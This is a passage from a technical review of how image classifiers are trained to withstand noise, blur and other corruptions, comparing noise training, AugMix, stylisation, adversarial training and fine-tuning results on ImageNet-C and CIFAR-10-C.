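In each batch, half the images stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from earlier versions so that the classifier remains robust to that noise. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower. A new generator also starts from scratch every third of an epoch, in case the old one has stopped finding new weaknesses.

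The method reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, 1.7 points more than training with noise of 0.5. On the 12 non-noise corruptions, the advantage was 0.6 points, a small gain given that the method requires a second network and a more complicated training process.

A version whose noise could form patterns of up to 3×3 pixels reached 39% accuracy on snow, compared with 36% for the original version. Adding photographs repainted in the style of artworks to the training data raised its overall accuracy to 52.6% and its accuracy on the 12 corruption types other than noise to 50.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy to 74.1%. AugMix, which uses no added noise, had almost the same accuracy on those 12 types (50.4%) and higher clean accuracy (77.5%).

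### How much noise each network can take

Rusak and colleagues also measured noise tolerance directly. For each test image, they chose a random noise pattern and strengthened it until the network misclassified the image. They recorded the length of the noise vector at that point and took the median over all images.

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx388\,\sigma$. Dividing the median lengths by 388 makes them easier to interpret because it puts them on roughly the same scale as the ImageNet-C settings.

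| Training | Median length | Per pixel value | Place on the ImageNet-C scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 0.10 | Between severity 1 (0.08) and 2 (0.12) |
| Noise of 0.5 | 74.8 | 0.19 | Just above severity 3 (0.18) |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 0.35 | Just below severity 5 (0.38) |

This calculation ignores clipping, which makes strong noise much smaller. Without clipping, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 should have a length of about 194, but Rusak and colleagues report an average of 135 after clipping. The last network's median of 136.7 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is beyond severity 5. The correction should be smaller for the other two networks.

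A network trained only on clean images and very noisy ones, at a strength of 0.5, typically makes its first error at only 0.19. This is because the test passes through intermediate strengths that were missing from its training. The same gap may also be why the network trained at several strengths did better on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise.

### Comparison with ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training makes tiny changes to each image. The changes are computed separately for each image and can have any pattern. Rusak and colleagues tested several networks that other researchers had trained this way. A ResNet-50 got 29.1% on ImageNet-C, 10 points less than the version without adversarial training, and a ResNet-152 fell from 45.0% to 35.0%. The ResNet-50 improved on pixelation, glass blur and JPEG compression, but almost completely failed on fog and low contrast.

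Part of the loss occurs because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a weaker classifier overall. In a separate test, it classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This 14.7-point loss is larger than its average loss under corruption, but it can't explain a 40-point loss on fog.

Training with noise also gave some protection against deliberate attacks. Under one attack that made very small changes to every pixel, the ordinary network classified 18.1% of images correctly, and the network trained with noise of 0.5 classified 28.1% correctly. The adversarially trained network reached 58.5%, so noise training is no substitute for adversarial training when deliberate attacks are the main concern.

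### Why the experiments disagree

Rusak and colleagues suggest three reasons why their noise training transferred better than earlier attempts. The earlier noise may have been the wrong strength, the training batches may have lacked clean images, and some networks started from random weights. No experiment varies all three factors separately, but we can partly test these explanations by comparing the studies.

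Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise than their reported standard deviation suggests. At its strongest, their uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.52, almost the same as in Rusak and colleagues' best setting. But they reduced the images to 30% of their original contrast, so the noise was equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.52 / 0.3 = 1.7 at full contrast, over four times that of ImageNet-C's severity 5. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, while ImageNet-C's impulse noise replaces at most 27% of the values.

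Dodge and Karam's experiment is a better comparison because it used noise in the ImageNet-C range, kept half of each batch clean and started from a pre-trained network. Training on noise raised accuracy on blurred images by about 2 points, averaged over their four datasets. Rusak and colleagues' network trained on noise at ImageNet-C strengths gained about 3 points on the four blur types, and their network trained with noise of 0.5 gained about 7.

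The two studies roughly agree at similar noise strengths, and stronger noise more than doubled the transfer to blur. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the blurs, datasets and networks differ. Even so, it makes noise strength the best supported of the three explanations. The best setting is somewhere between ImageNet-C's typical levels and the extremes that Geirhos and colleagues used.

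Including clean images in training is not enough to make robustness transfer to unseen corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of image, including ordinary photographs, and the networks still failed on the noise left out of training. Clean images may be more useful for protecting clean accuracy. Dodge and Karam report that the 2016 blur study found an even mix of sharp and blurred images best for a network that had to handle both.

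Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on noisy images for 120 epochs, and it did worse than the one they fine-tuned from a trained network. They give no accuracy for it, so the size of the difference is unknown.

A comparison on another architecture suggests that the second and third explanations matter less for unseen corruptions than they seem to. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* trained an Inception network from scratch with noise of random strength up to 0.4 on every image. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture with their own method and noise of 0.4. The averages below come from their published accuracies for each corruption.

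| Method | Clean | Three noise types | Other 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, every image noisy | 75.9% → 74.2% | 35.2% → 38.9% | 39.4% → 43.4% |
| Fine-tuned, half of the images clean | 77.2% → 78.1% | 40.3% → 59.9% | 42.0% → 46.9% |

On the 12 corruption types other than noise, the two networks gained 4.0 and 4.9 points. Nearly all of the difference between them is on the noise types, where one network gained under 4 points and the other almost 20. Much of this difference comes from the JPEG compression in the released ImageNet-C files, which lowered the first network's accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points. The fine-tuned network did far better on the same files, and it isn't clear why.

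### Fine-tuning a vision transformer

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, repeated the basic blur and noise experiment on a ViT-B/16. Despite the title, they used ordinary corruptions, not adversarial ones. They fine-tuned six versions of the model, each on 10,000 ImageNet validation images with one corruption at one strength, and tested them on 1,000 other images. The blur had a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 4 pixels.

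| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on blurred images | Correct class in top 5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 86.0% | 0.054 |
| Blur of 1 pixel | 72.5% | 90.5% | 0.046 |
| Blur of 2 pixels | 74.4% | 92.2% | 0.054 |
| Blur of 4 pixels | 75.3% | 92.9% | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on the mildest blur gave almost three-quarters of the largest accuracy gain. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points. The difference between the two stronger blur settings could therefore be due to chance, but the 10-point improvement over the original model is too large to be.

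Fine-tuning on blur or noise barely changed accuracy on the other corruption. The lack of transfer from noise to blur fits the noise strength explanation, since the strongest training noise, severity 4 (0.26), was about half of Rusak and colleagues' best setting. Clean accuracy also hardly changed, even though the training sets contained only corrupted images. A short fine-tuning run with small weight changes may preserve clean accuracy without clean training images.

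Gao and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model.

Applying the model's final classification step to the output of each earlier layer shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. By this measure, the fine-tuned models reached the correct answer on corrupted images in an earlier layer than the original model did, especially for blur. The models trained on the strongest corruption outperformed the others in the middle and later layers.

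This is compatible with the earlier finding that the first layers need the most adjustment. The method shows where the correct answer becomes readable, and a change in an early layer could take several more layers to make it readable. In addition, the older studies used convolutional networks.

Entropy, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to measure the spread of answers over categories, was also used to measure how widely each layer spread its attention over the image patches. Compared with clean images, corrupted images concentrated attention on fewer patches in the first layers and spread it more widely in later layers. Fine-tuning on blur reduced this spreading. Fine-tuning on noise had a visible effect only in about layers 2 to 5.

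A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gao and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the second-to-last layer and measured how similar the features of clean image patches were to those of the same patches after blurring. The distribution of these similarities was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning.

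Fine-tuning therefore didn't seem to work by making the model represent blurred patches like clean ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the improvement may not depend on fundamentally different features. However, they compared only image patches, while the model bases its answer on a separate summary of the whole image, which could have changed even if the patch representations changed little.

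### Learning the LAION-C distortions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a very large vision transformer to check whether their LAION-C distortions left enough information to recognise the object. The model had already been trained on two billion web images and then on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on over 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six LAION-C distortions applied.

| Distortion | Before | After |
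|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Clean images | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The gains were largest at high severity. The next table leaves out stickers and geometric shapes because their published results by severity level do not match the averages above.

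| Distortion | Fine-tuning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Before | 89.0% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| | After | 96.3% | 93.0% | 88.7% | 69.6% | 47.7% |
| Vertical lines | Before | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| | After | 95.9% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | Before | 95.9% | 86.2% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| | After | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.2% | 93.4% |

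Fine-tuning raised accuracy on level 5 vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, so almost all of the original loss was due to the model, not missing information. The cause is less clear for mosaic, where accuracy at level 5 reached only 47.7%. Either the distortion destroyed the remaining information or the model needed more training.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all six distortions, so the experiment provides no evidence about unseen ones. They don't recommend the method for improving robustness. They think the fine-tuned model probably relies on cues that people don't use, and ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

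### DistortionMix across 17 architectures

Most of these experiments used only one or two architectures. In *Enhanced Robustness in Image Classification through DistortionMix*, Fadhilah, Warsito and Faridah (2026) fine-tuned 17 ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 using their method, DistortionMix. It leaves 70% of the training images unchanged, randomly changes the contrast of 10%, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to another 10%, and turns 1% of the pixels black or white in the remaining 10%. The baseline models had the same fine-tuning without these changes, which makes them a better control than models with no further training.

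The table shows eight of the models. Corrupted accuracy is the average over 19 corruption types at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C.

| Model | Clean, baseline | Clean, DistortionMix | Corrupted, baseline | Corrupted, DistortionMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.6% | 88.8% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 90.7% | 93.4% | 63.3% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 94.6% | 68.2% | 77.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 92.8% | 95.0% | 67.6% | 80.8% |
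| EfficientNet-B2 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 88.0% | 89.7% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| ViT-Small | 95.2% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 82.8% |
| ViT-Base | 96.9% | 97.4% | 83.1% | 89.4% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on corrupted images for all 17 models, by 1.8 to 13.8 points and 7.6 on average. Accuracy on clean images rose for all but AlexNet. The two vision transformers were the most robust before and after fine-tuning, but they had been pre-trained on a larger dataset, so their lead isn't necessarily due to their architecture.

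The test includes all three image changes used in training. It covers contrast, Gaussian noise and impulse noise, as well as the closely related shot and speckle noise. Fadhilah and colleagues don't give baseline accuracies for each corruption, so readers can't separate the gain on trained corruptions from the gain on unseen ones.

If only the three overlapping types had improved, each would have had to gain about 87 points to raise ResNet-34's average over 19 types by 13.8 points. That is hardly possible, so some of the gain must have come from other corruptions. If shot and speckle noise improved too, about 52 points on each of the five types would be enough. The result could therefore come almost entirely from noise and contrast, with little or no transfer to blur or weather.

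Corruptions with the same name also differ between the training and test images. For training, Fadhilah and colleagues enlarged the 32-pixel images to at least 224 pixels before adding noise, which produces fine specks. In the test images, the noise was added before enlargement, so each damaged pixel becomes a patch at least seven pixels wide. This may partly explain why the best model's lowest accuracy, 72.9%, was on impulse noise, one of the corruptions it had trained on. The severity 5 images also have several times as many damaged values as the training images.

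Some of the detailed results are hard to believe. ViT-Small's accuracy on impulse noise rises from 76.9% at severity 4 to 86.1% at severity 5, although the noise gets stronger and each test uses 10,000 images. The improvement across all 17 models is more convincing than any figure for a single corruption or severity level.

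## Augmentation and adversarial training

Some training methods alter the images without reproducing the test corruptions, with the aim of more general robustness. Data augmentation alters them at random, while adversarial training adds small changes computed to increase the network's error.

### AugMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the augmentation method that later studies most often use for comparison. It alters a training image in four steps:

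1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as a small rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of colour shades, and apply them one after another. This is called a chain.
2. Make three such chains, each starting from the original image.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Average this mixture with the original image, again using a random weight.

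Suppose the original makes up 40% of the final image, and the three chains share the rest with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three altered versions then make up 30%, 18% and 12% of the image. Long chains can distort a photograph beyond recognition, but mixing short ones produces a lot of variety while keeping the image close to the original.

The method also changes the loss. For each photograph, the network makes predictions for the original ($p_0$) and for two AugMix versions ($p_1$ and $p_2$), and the loss is

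$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\sum_k p_i(k)\ln\frac{p_i(k)}{m(k)}$$

where $m$ is the average of the three predictions, $k$ runs over the classes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards the correct label on the original image. The second, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, penalises disagreement between the predictions. With two classes, if the network gives "dog" 90% on the original and 60% and 30% on the altered versions, the divergence is 0.14. It would be 0 if all three predictions were the same.

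Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately on a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer. The table shows its average error.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

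On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone gave 9.9 of the 15.7 points of improvement. Mixing and the consistency loss each helped further.

AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Corruption error fell for all 15 types, with reductions ranging from 7 points (brightness) to 21 points (contrast). Noise training, however, barely reduced error on fog and low contrast, or increased it. Tests with single wave patterns on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this difference, because AugMix made the network much less sensitive to medium and high frequencies without making it more sensitive to low ones.

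Some of the gain may have other causes. The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, longer than the standard schedule, and AugMix kept automatic contrast adjustment as one of its operations.

### Stylised images and later augmentations

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. It keeps the outlines of objects but replaces their colours and textures. One common version passes both pictures through a network and adjusts the photograph's features $c$ to have the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's features $s$:

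$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

A second network then turns the adjusted features back into an image. Random textures were originally meant to force a classifier to rely on shape. Burgert and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks don't depend mainly on texture makes this explanation less certain, but the method does improve robustness to corruptions. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, adding stylised images to the training set lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 73.3% but raised its clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%.

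DeepAugment passes photographs through an image-to-image network and randomly changes the network's internal features, producing distortions that would be hard to design by hand. PixMix mixes training images with fractals and other complex patterns. PRIME applies random changes to an image's colours, geometry and frequencies.

The table compares the mCE of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C, as listed in OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c*, a collection of published results.

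| Training | mCE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% |
| Stylised images | 69.3% |
| AugMix | 65.3% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4% |
| PRIME | 57.5% |
| PRIME with a consistency loss | 55.5% |
| PRIME and DeepAugment | 51.3% |
| PRIME with modified convolutional layers | 50.0% |

AugMix scores about 3 points better here than in the source above, and the ordinary network scores almost 4 points better. AugMix's improvement over the ordinary network is therefore similar in both sources, at 11 to 12 points.

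Better training has cut the mCE of this architecture by about a third. Larger models with more pre-training have even lower mCE. The best entry on the list is DINOv2, a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters, at 28.2%. The newest results on the list date from 2024, so it doesn't include DINOv3.

The highest CIFAR-10-C accuracy reported for an augmentation method is 93.54%, from Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They trained on a mix of real photographs and images from a generative model, repainted some of both in the styles of 1,000 paintings, and added TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength. The same approach reached 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. The previous leader on RobustBench, a public ranking, was NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with noise and with blends of different training images.

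Repainting half of the generated CIFAR-100 images made them statistically less like real photographs, raising their FID from the real images from 3.3 to 13.1. Yet accuracy on clean and corrupted images was highest when 40% to 50% of the generated images were repainted. Siedel and colleagues suggest that random textures do less harm than the slightly wrong ones a generative model produces.

The 93.54% score includes some corruptions the model saw in training, because TrivialAugment changes brightness and contrast. It also may not be the highest accuracy reached. The ViT-Base that Fadhilah and colleagues fine-tuned got 89.4% at severity 5 alone, so its average over all five levels could well exceed 93.54%, though it had also trained on some of the test corruptions.

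### The dispute over adversarial training

Adversarial training limits its changes to a budget $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value, and an $\ell_2$ budget caps the length of the whole change as a vector. For small budgets, one step is enough to find a harmful change. The program computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and adds $\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$ to the image.

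Earlier studies mostly found that adversarial training was useless or harmful against common corruptions. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, for example, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 10 points on ImageNet-C. Kireev and colleagues pointed out that these studies had used public networks whose budgets were chosen to resist attacks. They instead trained their own ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for some of the $\ell_2$ budgets.

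| Corruption | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 types | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| JPEG | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

A budget of 0.1 raised average accuracy by 8.8 points and lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.6%. A budget of 1 was slightly worse than no adversarial training. The $\ell_\infty$ results followed the same pattern, with average accuracy of 82.7% at a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual 8/255.

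Kireev and colleagues' results for individual corruption types don't quite support their conclusion that a small $\ell_2$ budget helps on every family of corruption. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell at every budget, by 11 and 13 points at 0.1. If brightness counts as weather, as in the original benchmark, the weather average fell from 86.3% to 85.8%. About two-thirds of the total gain came from the three noise types.

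Adversarial training may help most against noise because it pushes the nearest decision boundary further from each image. Under the flat-boundary formula from earlier in the report, which applies to noise but not to fog, doubling this distance from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce the errors caused by noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 from 4.8% of images to 0.04%.

The effect of adversarial training depends on the dataset as well as the budget. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the best $\ell_2$ budget raised average accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points at severity 1 and rose by 2.5 at severity 5. On CIFAR-10, the gain grew from 3.5 points at severity 1 to 13.9 at severity 5.

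One likely reason is the size of the corruptions. Severity-5 Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C has a length of about 5.3, roughly 50 times the best budget. On ImageNet-C, the length is about 147 before clipping, more than 700 times the largest $\ell_2$ budget that Kireev and colleagues tried on ImageNet-100 (0.2). They extended their search until the largest budget was no longer the best, so raising the budget doesn't solve this.

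Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from comparing small budgets on small images with large budgets on large ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the published accuracies for a full range of budgets cover only CIFAR-10. On that dataset, training with the usual large $\ell_\infty$ budget lowered accuracy by less than a point, compared with 10 points in Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

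Changing how the adversarial images are used can avoid some of the loss of accuracy. AdvProp, an earlier method, keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images and uses only the clean-image statistics after training. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 88.2% on fog, almost as high as the ordinary network's, and 82.9% overall.

Other variants of adversarial training help even on the full ImageNet-C. Discrete adversarial training makes its harmful changes to a compressed code for the image instead of to the pixels. According to OpenCodePapers, it lowered the mCE of a transformer with 632 million parameters from 33.8% to 31.4%. The failures on ImageNet-C are therefore specific to adversarial training with large pixel budgets.

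### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Wiemann and colleagues varied when noise is added during training rather than its form. Their method trains for five epochs on clean images, adds noise to every image for one epoch, and repeats. Some of their descriptions instead suggest that one epoch in every five is noisy. They trained a Wide ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. They averaged all results over five runs.

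The switch to noisy images can cause sudden, large changes to the weights. To prevent this, the method multiplies each noisy gradient by

$$p=f\cdot\frac{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|}{\|g_{\text{noisy}}\|}$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient from the last clean epoch and $f$ is 0.4. These gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights, and the scaling makes noisy updates 40% as large as clean ones.

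The main theoretical argument uses a second-order expansion of the loss around a clean image $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^\top\nabla L+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $\nabla L$ says how fast the loss changes with each pixel value and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply it curves. Gaussian noise has an average of zero, so the middle term disappears. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average loss becomes

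$$L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}$$

Training on Gaussian noise therefore penalises curvature equally at all pixels.

Impulse noise replaces a share $q$ of the pixel values with 0 or 1, each equally likely. The average change to a pixel of value $x_i$ is $q(\tfrac12-x_i)$, which is zero only for mid-grey. The gradient term therefore survives:

$$L(x)+q\sum_i\big(\tfrac12-x_i\big)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}+\frac q2\sum_i H_{ii}\big(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2\big)$$

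Wiemann and colleagues interpret the middle term as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input, strongest at very dark and very bright pixels. But the term can be negative, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make the gradient smaller. They show only that the gradient's size limits how large the term can get. The expansion also ignores interactions between pixels and assumes small changes, whereas their noise replaces up to 65% of pixel values. It helps show how the two noises differ, but it doesn't establish why the method works.

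The next table shows the ViT's error on clean images and at each severity level of ImageNet-C. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, without altering the images.

| Training | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.1% | 57.1% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| Impulse noise epochs | 20.0% | 56.1% | 60.7% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 80.0% |
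| Gaussian noise epochs | 19.5% | 53.7% | 58.8% | 65.5% | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 17.5% | 50.6% | 55.9% | 63.1% | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| AugMix | 17.8% | 49.9% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 69.5% | 76.8% |
| AugMix, Gaussian noise epochs | 17.5% | 49.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 67.4% | 74.7% |

Training with Gaussian noise lowered the average error by 3.4 points. Error fell by 2.9 points on the 12 corruption types other than noise, so most of the improvement transferred to corruptions not seen in training. AugMix lowered the average error by 7.1 points, about twice as much, and sharpness-aware minimisation lowered it by nearly as much as AugMix.

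AugMix improved the ViT's accuracy over ordinary training most at severity 3 (8.0 points) and least at severity 5 (5.3 points). These gains can be compared with those of two ResNet-18 networks that Kireev and colleagues trained with AugMix but without the consistency loss.

| Network and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | 7.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100-C | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
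| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | 4.6 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 |

On both ImageNet tests, the gain from augmentation peaks at moderate severity and shrinks at high severity. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain keeps growing with severity, probably because severity 5 is much milder there and leaves more information to recover.

Wiemann and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks benefit more from impulse noise and transformers from Gaussian noise. That fits their ImageNet results, where impulse noise lowered ResNet-50's error by 1.8 points and Gaussian noise by 0.9. It fits the CIFAR-100-C results less well, since Gaussian noise lowered the convolutional Wide ResNet's error by 5.1 points and impulse noise by 3.3.

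*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) varies the strength of blur on a schedule during training. This lowered the error on most corruption types in ImageNet-100-C, so schedules can be useful for blur as well as noise.

### An unexplained baseline

Wiemann and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 has an average error of 89.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with about 61% for the 2019 ResNet-50. Both figures are plain averages, which Wiemann and colleagues call "mCE". The two models have similar clean errors, at 25.8% and 23.9% respectively.

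The gap appears even on the easiest images. At severity 1, the error is 82.6%, compared with about 33% for the ResNet-50 that Zimmerli and colleagues tested. On brightness, it is 79.1%, compared with 32% for the 2019 network. The ViT's average error is also higher, at 69.5%, compared with 48.6% for the ViT-B/16 in Wang and colleagues' survey.

The study gives no reason, but its other results help narrow down the cause. On CIFAR-100-C, the Wide ResNet's error was 52.6% with ordinary training and 36.9% with AugMix, close to the 53.3% and 35.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the AugMix-trained ResNet-50 had an error of 55.3%, within the 53% to 59% that OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet r* lists for ResNet-50s with various augmentations.

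The networks therefore seem normal, and the problem probably lies in the ImageNet-C images or in how the program read them. A mismatched class list would have pushed the error to almost 100%, and cropping the images twice seems unlikely to add 50 points. Wrongly scaled pixel values or harsher corruption settings would better explain the error, but neither is confirmed.

The study tested every method the same way, so comparisons between them are still informative. Its absolute errors should not be compared with those of other studies. Its severity levels also need some caution, because "severity 1" may be a much stronger corruption here than in other studies.

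### When gains stop adding up

Researchers often combine methods, which usually works better than using either one alone, but the second method nearly always adds less than it would on its own. The table shows the improvement in percentage points, which is negative only for Mixup. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Relaxed perceptual training is a form of adversarial training developed by Kireev and colleagues that also perturbs the network's inner layers.

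| Added method | Measure | Alone | On top of another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images | ImageNet-C mCE | 7.3 | 3.5 (AugMix) |
| Gaussian noise epochs, ViT | ImageNet-C error | 3.4 | 1.6 (AugMix) |
| Noise in a random patch | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | 8.4 | 4.2 (TrivialAugment) |
| Relaxed perceptual training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | 9.5 | 1.0 (AugMix) |
| Mixup | CIFAR-10-C error | 4.6 | −2.1 (AugMix) |

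The gain is smaller partly because a better network has fewer errors left to fix. But relaxed perceptual training also removed a smaller share of them. It removed 37% of the ordinary network's errors and only 9% of those that remained after AugMix, so the two methods must largely correct the same mistakes.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that Mixup did harm because too much blending can make an image look like a different class from its label. NoisyMix also blends different images and still led RobustBench, so the details of the combination matter.

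The patch noise result comes from *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The paper is mainly about adaptive label smoothing, which lowers the target confidence for heavily altered training images so that the network isn't trained to make confident predictions on images that are hard to recognize. The method helped when training used a single kind of alteration, such as erasing part of the image. With TrivialAugment's varied operations, the benefit disappeared, and one strong version lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 87.1% to 85.4%.

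The same study shows that augmentation can improve accuracy on corrupted images without reducing clean accuracy. TrivialAugment raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4% on clean images and from 73.0% to 86.8% on corrupted ones. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image raised corrupted accuracy to 83.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 91.7%. Restricting the noise to a patch gave 94.3% on clean images and 81.4% on corrupted ones.

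Other methods have a setting that trades accuracy on clean images against accuracy on corrupted ones. In Wiemann and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests with Gaussian noise, making updates from noisy images twice as large as those from clean images, instead of 40% as large, lowered the error on corrupted images from 47.5% to 43.5%. It also raised the error on clean images from 24.9% to 26.9%, above the 25.7% of a network trained without noise.

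Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how corrupted the images will be. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues tested another group's network, which had undergone a heavier form of adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 71.5%, against 86.6% for their ordinary network, and it was still behind at severity 3. At severity 5 it was ahead, by 29.1% to 25.4%, but it was also the larger network.

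## Fine-tuning on clean images for a new task

Most fine-tuning adapts a network to a new task without training it on corrupted images. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a pre-trained network on its own clean scans. Any robustness in the resulting classifier then has to come from pre-training, and fine-tuning can destroy it.

### How fine-tuning can damage features

A new task has new classes, so the network needs a new last layer to turn its features into class scores. This layer usually starts from random weights. Full fine-tuning then updates every weight. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) argues that this can damage previously useful features.

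A simplified network, whose features $f$ are a linear function of the pixels, shows how. After one training step on a clean image $x$, the features of any other image $x'$ change by

$$\Delta f(x')=-\eta\,(x\cdot x')\,W^\top(p-y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $W$ holds the weights of the last layer, $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. While $W$ is still random, the features move in an arbitrary direction. They move most for images similar to $x$ and hardly at all for unrelated ones, so the last layer adapts to features that unfamiliar images don't have. But random noise barely changes $x\cdot x'$, so this model explains errors on unfamiliar images better than errors on noisy ones.

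Three common alternatives change the features less:

- **Training only the last layer** leaves the features as they were, but the new task has to make do with them.
- **Training the last layer first and then the whole network** means that $W$ is no longer random when the features start to move, and the errors $p-y$ are smaller.
- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $M$ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, $M+BA$. For a 768×768 matrix and a thickness, or rank, of 8, that means 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

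On ten test sets that differed from the training images, accuracy averaged 59.3% after full fine-tuning, 66.2% after training only the last layer, and 68.9% after training the last layer and then fine-tuning the whole network. These sets contained unfamiliar photographs and drawings, not images with common corruptions.

### Robust backbones on new tasks

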